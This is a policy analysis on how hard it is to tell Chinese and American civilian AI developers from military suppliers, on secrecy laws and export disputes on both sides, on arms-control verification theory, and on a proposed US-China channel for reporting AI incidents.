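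The published notices also cover only part of the army's purchases. They omit classified contracts, and a firm that does well on a public contract can later win others by private invitation. An outsider may therefore see a company's first small job for the army and miss the larger ones that follow.

Changes in the number of notices are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20% by the study's own counts, though it reports 16%. If the number had fallen, the army might have been buying less AI, or buying as much as before and announcing less of it, so an analyst who treated the fall as a sign of restraint could have been rewarding concealment.

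The army does have a reason to keep publishing its requests to suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a follow-up study of these requests, found them strikingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, including tools for making and detecting deepfakes. The researchers think the army is probably trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry, who would not otherwise know what it needs. To that extent, the policy of bringing civilian firms into defence work makes the work easier for foreigners to see.

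### When the army downloads a model

Open weights complicate the picture because an army can use a company's model without ever dealing with the company. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees cited these military purchasing records among others:

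- In October 2024 the army wanted GLM, the model family of the Beijing developer Zhipu, to run on a military office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax on an internal network with no internet access.
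- On July 2 it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
- On July 10 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, where the model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

These records are good evidence of what the army wanted, but they do not show that the systems were delivered or worked. The committees also cited no real operation that relied on DeepSeek. There is more direct evidence that hackers use it. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated hacking groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work.

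The army can do all this without DeepSeek's help by buying servers from a hardware firm, downloading the weights and paying an integrator to make them work together. American companies do much the same. Airbnb told the House investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support, and that it has not paid or signed a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. Running Qwen does not by itself make Alibaba a contractor to the user, whether the user is Airbnb or the PLA.

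Foreign developers would fail such a test too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation drawing on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. That does not make either company a supplier to the PLA.

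The committees also reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, whose work is thought to include signals intelligence and cyber espionage, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They could have been commissioning hacking tools, or asking how to install a model they had already downloaded. The visits are a good reason to investigate Zhipu further, but they don't establish what it does for the military.

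### What an American listing means

The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a defence law, names 188 entities. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on June 8, 2026. Tencent had been on the list since 2025. Listing brings few immediate penalties, but it limits access to Pentagon contracts and research money and serves as a warning to investors that harsher measures may follow. The Commerce Department's separate Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it, including Zhipu.

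A company can be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies without being controlled by the military. Congress asked for companies that the Chinese military and security forces control, but also for companies that contribute to the defence industrial base. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, reported that the Pentagon bases its case against Alibaba on alleged affiliations with the commission that manages state-owned assets and with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, through which it says Alibaba contributes to the defence industry. Alibaba replied that it has no relationship with the commission, that all companies operating in China, including American ones, must comply with the ministry, and that "a regulator is not an affiliate".

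Alibaba's argument is stronger on this point. The ministry oversees defence universities, so a research partnership with it could be evidence of military ties, but complying with its rules is not. The Pentagon may have stronger unpublished evidence, and Alibaba could be doing military work unrelated to either body. But on the grounds Tang reports, the listing is very weak evidence that Alibaba builds anything for the army.

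The list's history is another reason for caution. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a version that included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, then withdrew it within minutes. That version had removed two memory chipmakers, which the June version restored. The chipmakers' military ties are unlikely to have changed much in four months, so officials in Washington had probably changed their minds about the evidence or the diplomacy.

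Company denials need the same scrutiny. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the label. Alibaba's statement in court that it holds no military certification or licence is more useful than a general denial, which is easy to make, because one document could disprove it.

American courts have given the companies little help with the label itself. A judge ruled against the drone maker DJI in 2025, and DJI has appealed. Alibaba won a narrower case in October 2026, as *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026) reports. The judge held that the government cannot refuse Pentagon contracts to companies merely because their lobbyists also work for Alibaba, but Alibaba remains on the list.

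A developer's absence from American sanctions lists is even weaker evidence that it does not work for the military. McFaul and his colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data were not under American sanctions.

### Investigating one developer

Searching public records is a better way to judge whether a particular developer works for the military than consulting a list. The necessary records are often available, though scattered and mostly in Chinese.

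1. *Ownership.* Trace the owners through the company registry to actual people, and repeat the search for subsidiaries and former subsidiaries. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company, won 20 contracts in the CSET data, more than any other nontraditional vendor. Its former parent, iFlytek, had reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives.
2. *Contracts.* Search award notices for every name found in the first step, and read what the army bought. "Supplied a server" and "developed a targeting algorithm" are different findings. Finding no contract is weak evidence of innocence, because the army does not publish everything.
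3. *Staff.* Look for founders and senior engineers who came from the defence industry. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, which later sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. Engineers everywhere change jobs, so this step is mainly useful for deciding where to look next.
4. *Joint laboratories.* Find out who pays, who directs the work and whether the partner is a military unit or just a university with some defence projects. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has signed research agreements with state aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and it also won 15 AI-related military contracts.
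5. *Patents and papers.* Look for military co-authors and military purposes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, for example, holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms. A military paper that merely cites or runs a company's model implicates its authors, not the company.

The investigator can then place the strongest confirmed link on a scale:

| Link | Example | What it says about the developer |
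|---|---|---|
| 1. The army runs a model that anyone can download | DeepSeek in the July notices | Nothing about its intentions |
| 2. Military personnel are in contact with the developer | The visits to Zhipu | There may be a channel, purpose unknown |
| 3. The developer does research with a defence body | Shanghai Jiao Tong's agreements | It shares knowledge, perhaps for civilian ends |
| 4. The developer sells the army a standard product | JOUAV, a drone maker with customers in 40 countries | It accepts the army as a customer |
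| 5. The developer builds to the army's order | iFlytek Digital's speech-processing system | It works for the army |

The examples are graded on the evidence discussed here, so a firm could move up the scale if someone found a contract. Large institutions also need more than one grade. Tsinghua University won seven AI-related military contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Tsinghua scholars also advise the Foreign Ministry and are among the most natural partners for Americans in talks about AI safety. The contracts do not make the whole university an arms maker, but a safety laboratory there may have neighbours doing defence work.

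### Why most warnings can be false

When few firms do military work, even a good indicator can flag more firms wrongly than correctly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 2,000 Chinese AI firms (5%) do defence work, and that an indicator, such as a founder from the defence industry, flags 60% of those firms and 5% of the rest. It would flag 60 firms correctly and 95 wrongly.

- It correctly flags 60 of the 100 firms that do defence work.
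- It wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 that do not.
- Of the 155 flagged firms, 60 do defence work, which is about 39%.

In this example, about four in ten flagged firms do defence work, compared with 5% of all firms. A flag therefore justifies a closer look but not a sanction, since most flagged firms do no defence work. The indicator also misses 40 military suppliers.

A second indicator with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, because about 88% of the firms that both flagged would then do defence work. In practice the mistakes often coincide. A civilian start-up in a city full of defence institutes will tend to have both a founder from one of them and a research agreement with another, so the second flag adds less evidence than it appears to. The result also depends on the share of firms doing defence work in the group being checked.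 Among military drone specialists that share may be far above 5%, so a single flag could be enough to convince most people.

One real indicator came close to the 60% in the example. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker rates Chinese universities by the risk that their research helps the military. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts in the CSET data, 29 (57%) were rated "high" or "very high", 14 were rated medium or low, and eight were not in the tracker. The calculation also needs the rate of false alarms, which cannot be worked out from the CSET study because it did not examine universities without contracts.

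### American developers as seen from Beijing

A Chinese analyst who applied the same five steps to American developers would find the work easier and the results more alarming. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. Each ceiling is about a third of the $535.5 million in priced contracts that McFaul and his colleagues found for the whole PLA over two years, though the Pentagon may spend less than the ceiling and the Chinese figure leaves out secret contracts.

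OpenAI's staff links to the military are just as visible. In 2024 it put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, on its board. Kevin Weil, then its chief product officer, joined the US Army Reserve as an officer in 2025. On the scale above, the Pentagon contracts put all four American companies at level 5, while the July notices put DeepSeek at level 1. A Chinese official could fairly ask why Alibaba counts as a military company because of its regulator if OpenAI does not count as one because of its Pentagon contract.

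American companies generally announce their defence work, and they can refuse it. In 2018, Google chose not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing that in public. But American companies cannot always refuse, because the Defense Production Act lets the president require them to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. Much of the work is also classified, so a Chinese analyst who knows that a contract exists often does not know what the company does under it.

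China also has blacklists, and two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list, China announced sanctions on ten American military-related companies. If each government treats the other country's leading AI developers as part of that country's military, most of the scientists who could compare safety tests will work for organisations that the other side has blacklisted or distrusts.

### Why the overlap makes agreements hard

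Civilian and military AI are hard to separate, which affects any treaty that tries to limit only the military kind. In a 2023 article in *International Organization*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. Nearly all technology is dual use, with both civilian and military purposes, so dual use alone cannot explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe argued that two features matter.

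The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one. If the two look alike, a state needs more intrusive inspections to catch cheating. The second is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. If it is everywhere, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others, including military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies since the sixteenth century, some of them in more than one period, and sorted them roughly like this:

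| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s. The superpowers limited them without inspections. | Warships between the world wars. The naval powers limited them and relied on their own intelligence. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology. Most states accepted inspections. | Anti-satellite weapons. The superpowers tried three times and failed. |

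Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked for inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets still flew from large, well-known pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached a deal. With satellites, military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. The Soviets even wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as an anti-satellite weapon.

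Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. The Chinese purchasing records support them, both on how hard it is to tell military uses from civilian ones and on how widely AI has spread. Within eight days in July 2026, the PLA asked for the same model family for a hospital task and for practising cyberattacks. An inspector who looked at the downloaded weights could not have told which use they were for, and the PLA could have switched from one to the other in an afternoon. Airbnb uses Qwen to answer customers, and Qwen was also a candidate for a Chinese command system. Inspecting every place that runs it would expose much of the economy to inspectors.

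The prediction has weaknesses, however. Vaynman and Volpe placed only five technologies in the dead zone, and one of them, biotechnology, got a treaty, though one with serious verification problems. They also left components and supporting technologies, such as microprocessors and communications, out of their data. Much of AI is more like those technologies than like a weapon, so their forecast goes beyond the cases they tested. They think including such technologies would have made their pattern look stronger. But they excluded them partly because states had little to gain from limiting them, and states may have more to gain from limiting AI.

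How hard it is to tell military AI from civilian AI depends on the system. A chatbot on an army server is nearly impossible to tell from a civilian one, but a drone carrying missiles is visibly military. The first of the two problems, separating military from civilian use, arises only if an agreement treats them differently. A rule that applied to every very large training run, whoever paid for it, would not require an inspector to decide whether Alibaba is a military company. The second problem would remain, because the inspector would still have access to a building that holds commercial and possibly military secrets.

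Vaynman and Volpe suggest governing what states do with AI instead of what they possess. A ban on attacking hospitals with AI, for instance, would apply regardless of who built the model or whether the army paid for it. They acknowledge that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

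## Why each government withholds information about its AI

A government may refuse to show something because it is cheating, but also because a rival could use the information. Chinese law restricts what firms, scientists and officials may show to foreigners, and the penalties include prison. An American inspector who wanted to count the chips in a Chinese data centre would therefore need more than the owner's consent. American law leaves private developers freer to talk, but the US government classifies its own tests of their models, and the developers keep some of their strongest models from the public.

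### What Chinese law forbids

The broadest restriction is the State Secrets Law, which China revised in February 2024. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter bearing on national security and interests that only a limited number of people may know for a limited time. Secrets can come from defence, diplomacy, science and technology, economic development, and any other area that the national secrecy administration adds. Ross (2024) points out in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the revision kept this wide definition.

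In China, the result of a safety test becomes a state secret only if someone classifies it, normally the head of the organisation that produced it or a person whom the head appoints. Foreigners cannot look up the criteria, because the authorities announce the detailed lists of secret matters only to those concerned, under an article included in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024). An organisation in doubt can ask the secrecy administration for a ruling, but it is quicker and safer to say nothing.

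The revision added a provision on data that become secret only when combined. One data centre's electricity bill is probably harmless, but a table of the chips and power use of every large data centre in China might not be. Any declaration of China's computing power would have to contain something like that table.

It has also become harder to tell who may authorise an exception. Under the 2010 text, an organisation that needed to give a secret to foreigners had to get approval from the relevant department of the central or provincial government and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 text only requires the organisation to follow "relevant state provisions". A central party body leads secrecy work nationwide, and a request of any importance would probably go to that body.

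Chinese secrecy law still gives the leadership wide discretion to release information. When an office decides to publish something it classified in the course of its own work, official publication counts as declassification. The government could therefore release a secret test result in a day, even though a scientist in Shanghai cannot decide alone to send it to the US government.

A separate article of China's revised State Secrets Law covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that this category is aimed at government bodies rather than companies, and that a 2005 law already required civil servants to keep work secrets. That should reassure private developers, but it is less helpful for the AI Dialogue, where the Chinese participants are officials. The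 provision also applies to organisations that handle state secrets, so it could bind a state-backed laboratory.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 covers unclassified information. According to DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), no one may give data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or law enforcement body without approval from the relevant Chinese authorities. Fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. The law also restricts exports of "important data", which ministries and regions list in their own catalogues, and controls "core national data" even more strictly.

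It is debatable whether the ban on helping foreign law enforcement would stop a Chinese laboratory from sending test results to CAISI, the American testing centre. CAISI does not prosecute anyone, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, so a careful Chinese lawyer would ask for permission first. The legal article containing the ban also lets the authorities answer foreign requests under treaties and agreements. If the two governments wanted their laboratories to exchange results, they could authorise it in an agreement.

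China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, makes people cautious even about unclassified material. It extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and items "related to national security and interests", a phrase it doesn't define. An engineer who tells a foreign colleague about a flaw in a model is very unlikely to go to prison for it, but can't be sure and gains little by taking the risk.

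### Researchers who need permission to travel

Data laws cannot stop people from taking what they know abroad, so China also restricts who can travel. The State Secrets Law requires staff with access to secrets to get approval before going abroad, and it restricts their travel for a period after they leave the job. In 2026 Beijing extended similar controls to private AI companies. Bloomberg reported on September 28 that some top AI staff at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed official permission to travel since earlier in the year, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026). The authorities had since told some AI and chip founders and executives that their spouses and children would also need permission, even for short trips. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not describe a complete ban, and it was unclear whether the family rule applied to everyone under restriction.

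New State Council rules that took effect on September 15 allow officials to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export control or technology transfer rules and the breach could endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story, describes the rules in the context of a technology race in which China and the United States accuse each other of stealing AI.

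The main motive seems to be fear of losing people and technology rather than a wish to hide accidents. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), drawing on the same Bloomberg report, links the travel limits to Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, which Beijing later forced Meta to undo. Whatever the motive, a Chinese engineer who wants to compare safety test methods with Americans at a conference abroad may now need the state's permission. Those who do come may be less candid because they know officials approved the trip, though their presence is at least a sign that Beijing doesn't object to the meeting.

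### The Chinese argument for saying little

Chinese officials' case against transparency comes from nuclear diplomacy and long predates concern about language models. The United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China and can publish its total without much danger, because no enemy could destroy them all in a first strike. A smaller force depends more on the enemy not knowing how many weapons it has or where they are. On this view, equal transparency harms the weaker side more.

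Chinese officials therefore believe that a country should make its intentions clear before it reveals its capabilities. They point to China's pledge, in place since 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first, and invite other nuclear powers to match it. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government keeps to this position and expects the countries with the largest arsenals to disarm first. American officials usually reply that they would rather count missiles, because missiles take years to build and a leader can change intentions overnight.

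In July 2024 China suspended its talks with Washington on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, after one round the previous November. The Foreign Ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Nothing in the talks had changed, so the suspension showed that Beijing was willing to use them as leverage in another dispute. China lost little by doing so, since the talks had not yet produced anything it would miss. Four months later Xi still joined Biden in Lima in affirming human control over nuclear weapons, a statement that required neither side to reveal anything. A channel for AI incidents would be vulnerable to the same kind of interruption unless both governments came to depend on it.

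For AI, the argument is mainly about chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have found both legal and illegal ways around the shortage, including smuggling. If China declared which chips its laboratories use and where, American officials would learn which supplies to cut off next. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, describes a widespread Chinese belief that American talk of AI security hides an intention to contain China's development.

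Some Americans have given the Chinese good reason to think so. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the AI talks at an event in July 2026. Chow reported that she asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chu no longer speaks for the government, but given her former job, a Chinese official deciding what to put in a declaration would be foolish to ignore her remark.

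The Chinese argument that transparency hurts the weaker side fits some kinds of information much better than others. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, from which Americans can learn a great deal about what those models can do. The developers evidently don't think this openness always hurts the weaker side, and a good public model wins customers and prestige. The argument supports secrecy about the supply of chips, but secrecy about whether a model helps people build biological weapons is harder to defend. The US government could do little with that result, and could often get it by downloading the model and testing it.

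Concealment also has a drawback that the argument leaves out. An American planner who cannot see what AI capabilities China has will tend to assume the worst and ask for stricter controls, which gives Beijing another reason to hide them.

### What Washington keeps secret

A Chinese analyst faces different obstacles. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up classified cyber tests. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers that take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

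The tests and the threshold that a model must cross are both secret. Asia Society's analysts explain that a public threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do and what they cannot defend against. This worry is reasonable and closely resembles China's. But secrecy also creates a practical problem for the AI Dialogue. To agree with China on a level of capability at which both sides take extra care, American officials would have to declassify their own threshold or invent a second one for diplomatic use. China would also struggle to interpret American silence about a model, which might mean that the NSA found it harmless, that the NSA found it dangerous and said nothing, or that the developer never submitted it.

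CAISI's public evaluations are reportedly paused while the government puts the order into effect. The pause has also deprived China, like everyone else, of one of its few official sources of information on how the American government measures AI.

Secrecy is easier to justify for tests of nuclear knowledge. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, has tested in a Top Secret environment whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Publishing the questions with the correct answers would help such a person. But the agency and Anthropic also built software that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, even though the test results have to stay secret.

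American companies also withhold AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. It gave access to a small group of organisations and later added 150 more. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency also had to wait for an invitation. The Commerce Department separately used export control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards.

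Anthropic had a good safety reason for holding Mythos back, since attackers as well as defenders could use it to find flaws. From Beijing's perspective, though, an American company had announced a powerful cyberweapon and shared it with the US government, and China could not check how strong it was or what Washington was doing with it. Washington would be rightly alarmed if a Chinese developer did the same.

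### The accusation of copying

On September 8, 2026, twelve days before the talks in New York, three US agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless".

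The technique at issue is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission, often through many accounts to avoid detection.

Most of the evidence would be in the American developers' records of who asked what. Those records could show a pattern of suspicious questions, but connecting the accounts to a particular Chinese firm may take intelligence that the agencies won't publish. China's flat denial is no easier to check. InternetUA relays a Gizmodo report of September 23 that China's Cyberspace Administration was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. Forwarding a user's question to Claude is not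 the same as training on the answer, and the regulator may mainly care about Chinese data leaving the country. But if the report is right, Beijing thought at least some suspicions about the firms' use of American models were worth investigating.

The accusation affects verification because testing a model and copying it both begin with asking it questions and recording the answers. An American developer that let a Chinese institute evaluate an unreleased model would have to worry that the answers might become training material. The risk is probably manageable, since a safety test needs far fewer questions than a copying campaign and the developer could limit the number. The developer could also run the test itself while the Chinese institute watched. Still, after September 8 an American executive would find it hard to explain to shareholders why the company had let a Chinese institute test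 a new model.

### How much monitoring a deal can bear

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states refuse inspections that could help them agree to end an arms race. Both states would save money by stopping, and the usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

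"Why Arms Control Is So Rare", by Coe and Vaynman, argues that states seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors see more than they came to check. At a missile base, for example, they would see how it is guarded and where to bomb it. Vaynman and Volpe later raised the same problem about widespread technologies. An agreement therefore has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency and security requirements. To meet the first, monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. To meet the second, it must reveal so little else that the monitoring side would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. When no level of monitoring meets both, the states keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

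In the model, a state is deterred from cheating when

*chance that cheating comes to light × what the cheater then loses ≥ expected gain from cheating − cost of trying.*

Some invented numbers illustrate how this produces a minimum level of monitoring. Suppose a secret programme has a 20% chance of success in a given period. Success would be worth 40 to the cheater, the attempt would use resources worth 0.4, and the cheater would lose benefits worth 10 if the other side found out.

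- The temptation to cheat is 0.2 × 40 − 0.4 = 7.6.
- Coe and Vaynman assume that a successful programme becomes known at once. In the 80% of cases where it has not yet succeeded, only monitoring can expose it.
- If monitoring catches 70% of those cases, the total chance of exposure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The expected loss is then 7.6, which just cancels the temptation.

So the monitoring side needs at least a 70% chance of detection. Now suppose that the monitored side can accept an exposure cost of at most 4, because beyond that point the other side would gain more by using the information against it than by keeping the deal. The two governments consider these methods one at a time:

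| Method | Chance of detection (at least 70%) | Exposure cost (at most 4) | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 30% | 1 | No, too little detection |
| Chip counts | 60% | 3 | No, too little detection |
| Code inspection | 90% | 9 | No, too much exposure |
| A new method | 75% | 3.5 | Yes |

Until the new method exists, negotiators cannot reach an agreement based on any single method, however much goodwill they have. Once it exists, two governments can sign one without trusting each other any more than before. This is the best argument for funding verification research even when relations are bad.

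Combining methods might help sooner. If satellites and chip counts missed violations independently, together they would catch 72% (1 − 0.7 × 0.4) at a total cost of 4, which is just enough. But a government hiding a data centre from satellites would presumably leave its chips out of the count as well. Both methods would then miss the same violations, and together they might catch little more than the 60% that chip counts catch alone.

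The assumption that a successful secret program will reveal itself fits AI badly. A country that has built a new missile will probably test it, but a developer that has secretly trained a powerful model can keep it on a server and tell nobody. If only monitoring can expose the program, the required chance of detection in this example rises from 70% to 76%. The new method would then be slightly inadequate, because its chance of detection is 75%.

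The theory has a good deal of historical support. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, which it was in fact trying to do. The inspectors never saw enough to reassure Washington, and the United States invaded in 2003. Likewise, if China refused to admit inspectors to a data centre, that would be only weak evidence that it was breaking a rule there.

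The theory also helps explain why the great powers limited warships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, and France would not accept broader limits without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers accepted inspections only where both thought the inspections would reveal few secrets.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be harsher for closed states, where the press is not free and the sites in question belong to the military. Inspectors there can learn about corruption, dissent or economic weakness as well as weapons. On that basis, the same inspection would harm China more than the United States, as Chinese officials have always said. Private companies own most American AI data centres, and newspapers write about them constantly. But some of those companies also do classified work for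 the Pentagon, and inspectors might get close to that work, so the American advantage is smaller than it looks.

### Does trust have to come first?

Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while in China's diplomatic culture trust is more often a precondition for cooperation. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, similarly told Lim and Kok of the New York talks that substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust.

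Taken literally, the position that trust must come first would rule out most arms control. States check each other because they don't trust each other, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while each suspected the other of wanting to destroy it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust, because the other side would notice cheating quickly and respond. An American critic could add that "trust first" is a convenient position for a government that would rather not be checked. Some critics quoted by ChinaFile suspect that Beijing will use the AI talks mostly to complain about export controls.

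Not all Chinese scholars hold this position, and Xiao herself doesn't hold it consistently. She considers strategic trust in AI unrealistic for now, but still recommends exchanging information about system failures and agreeing on basic safety principles to make miscalculation less likely. Sun Chenghao, who works at the same Tsinghua centre, told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents does not require strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

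The two sides do need an interest in a deal beforehand. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the details of verification matter only once both governments are open to an agreement in principle. Governments can become open to one for reasons unrelated to trust. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by unrest at home can make arms control possible between enemies.

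The usual reply to the Chinese objection does not address the fact that monitoring lets the United States check whether China is keeping its promise, but gives China no way to check what the United States does with everything else the monitors saw. China would have to trust Washington on this or insist on a method that reveals almost nothing beyond compliance. An American developer that fears distillation would face the same choice with Chinese monitors.

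A government could promise not to use disclosed information for export controls or sanctions. Such a promise would be useful because officials who broke it openly would probably lose access, but a hidden breach would be hard to detect. CAISI, the US office best able to interpret a Chinese declaration, is part of the Commerce Department, which also sets chip export controls. If the department tightened those controls a month after receiving a declaration, Beijing could not easily tell whether the declaration had influenced the new rules or officials had already been planning them.

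## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

A government reveals much less by warning another government about an accident than by admitting its inspectors, because it decides what the warning says. This helps explain why China and the United States agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 but not on any inspections. However, they published only one matching sentence each, and a channel needs much more than that to work in a crisis.

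### What the two governments have made public

In New York, Bessent proposed a channel for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. He described it as a way to communicate, not a treaty, and spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency".

Beijing has been less specific. Its account of the New York talks listed AI as a topic but did not mention the American proposal. When a reporter asked in late September whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue the talks but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

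Bessent speaks of alerting and notifying, but the text both governments published in September mentions only a communication channel. A duty to notify requires the side with the problem to call, whereas with only a channel, the side that has been hit may have to call and ask. Neither government has said which it agreed to. By mid-November, they had also set no public deadline for reports and had not settled the staffing, the reporting threshold or the receiver's duties.

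### What earlier lines got right

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate, and the leaders sometimes relied on public radio broadcasts instead. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried typed text because leaders who need interpreters can easily mishear each other by phone. They first used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going to investigate. An AI channel would need to carry similar messages, in which one government explains something the other can see before the other draws the wrong conclusion.

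The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement followed years of collisions and mock attacks between American and Soviet warships. It barred captains from actions such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and had the navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés. Naval officers, who knew the subject and had practical reasons to want fewer collisions, also met every year to review what had gone wrong.

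In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which still exchange arms control notifications around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side notifies the other of a long-range missile test at least 24 hours ahead, giving the date, the launch area and the area of impact. The duty officer fills in a form and does not have to decide whether the test is worth reporting. The other side can also observe the launch and check whether the notification was accurate.

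The record with China is worse. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Bill Clinton's call, according to the security website War on the Rocks. In 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to respond. In February 2023 Chinese officials would not take American calls about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

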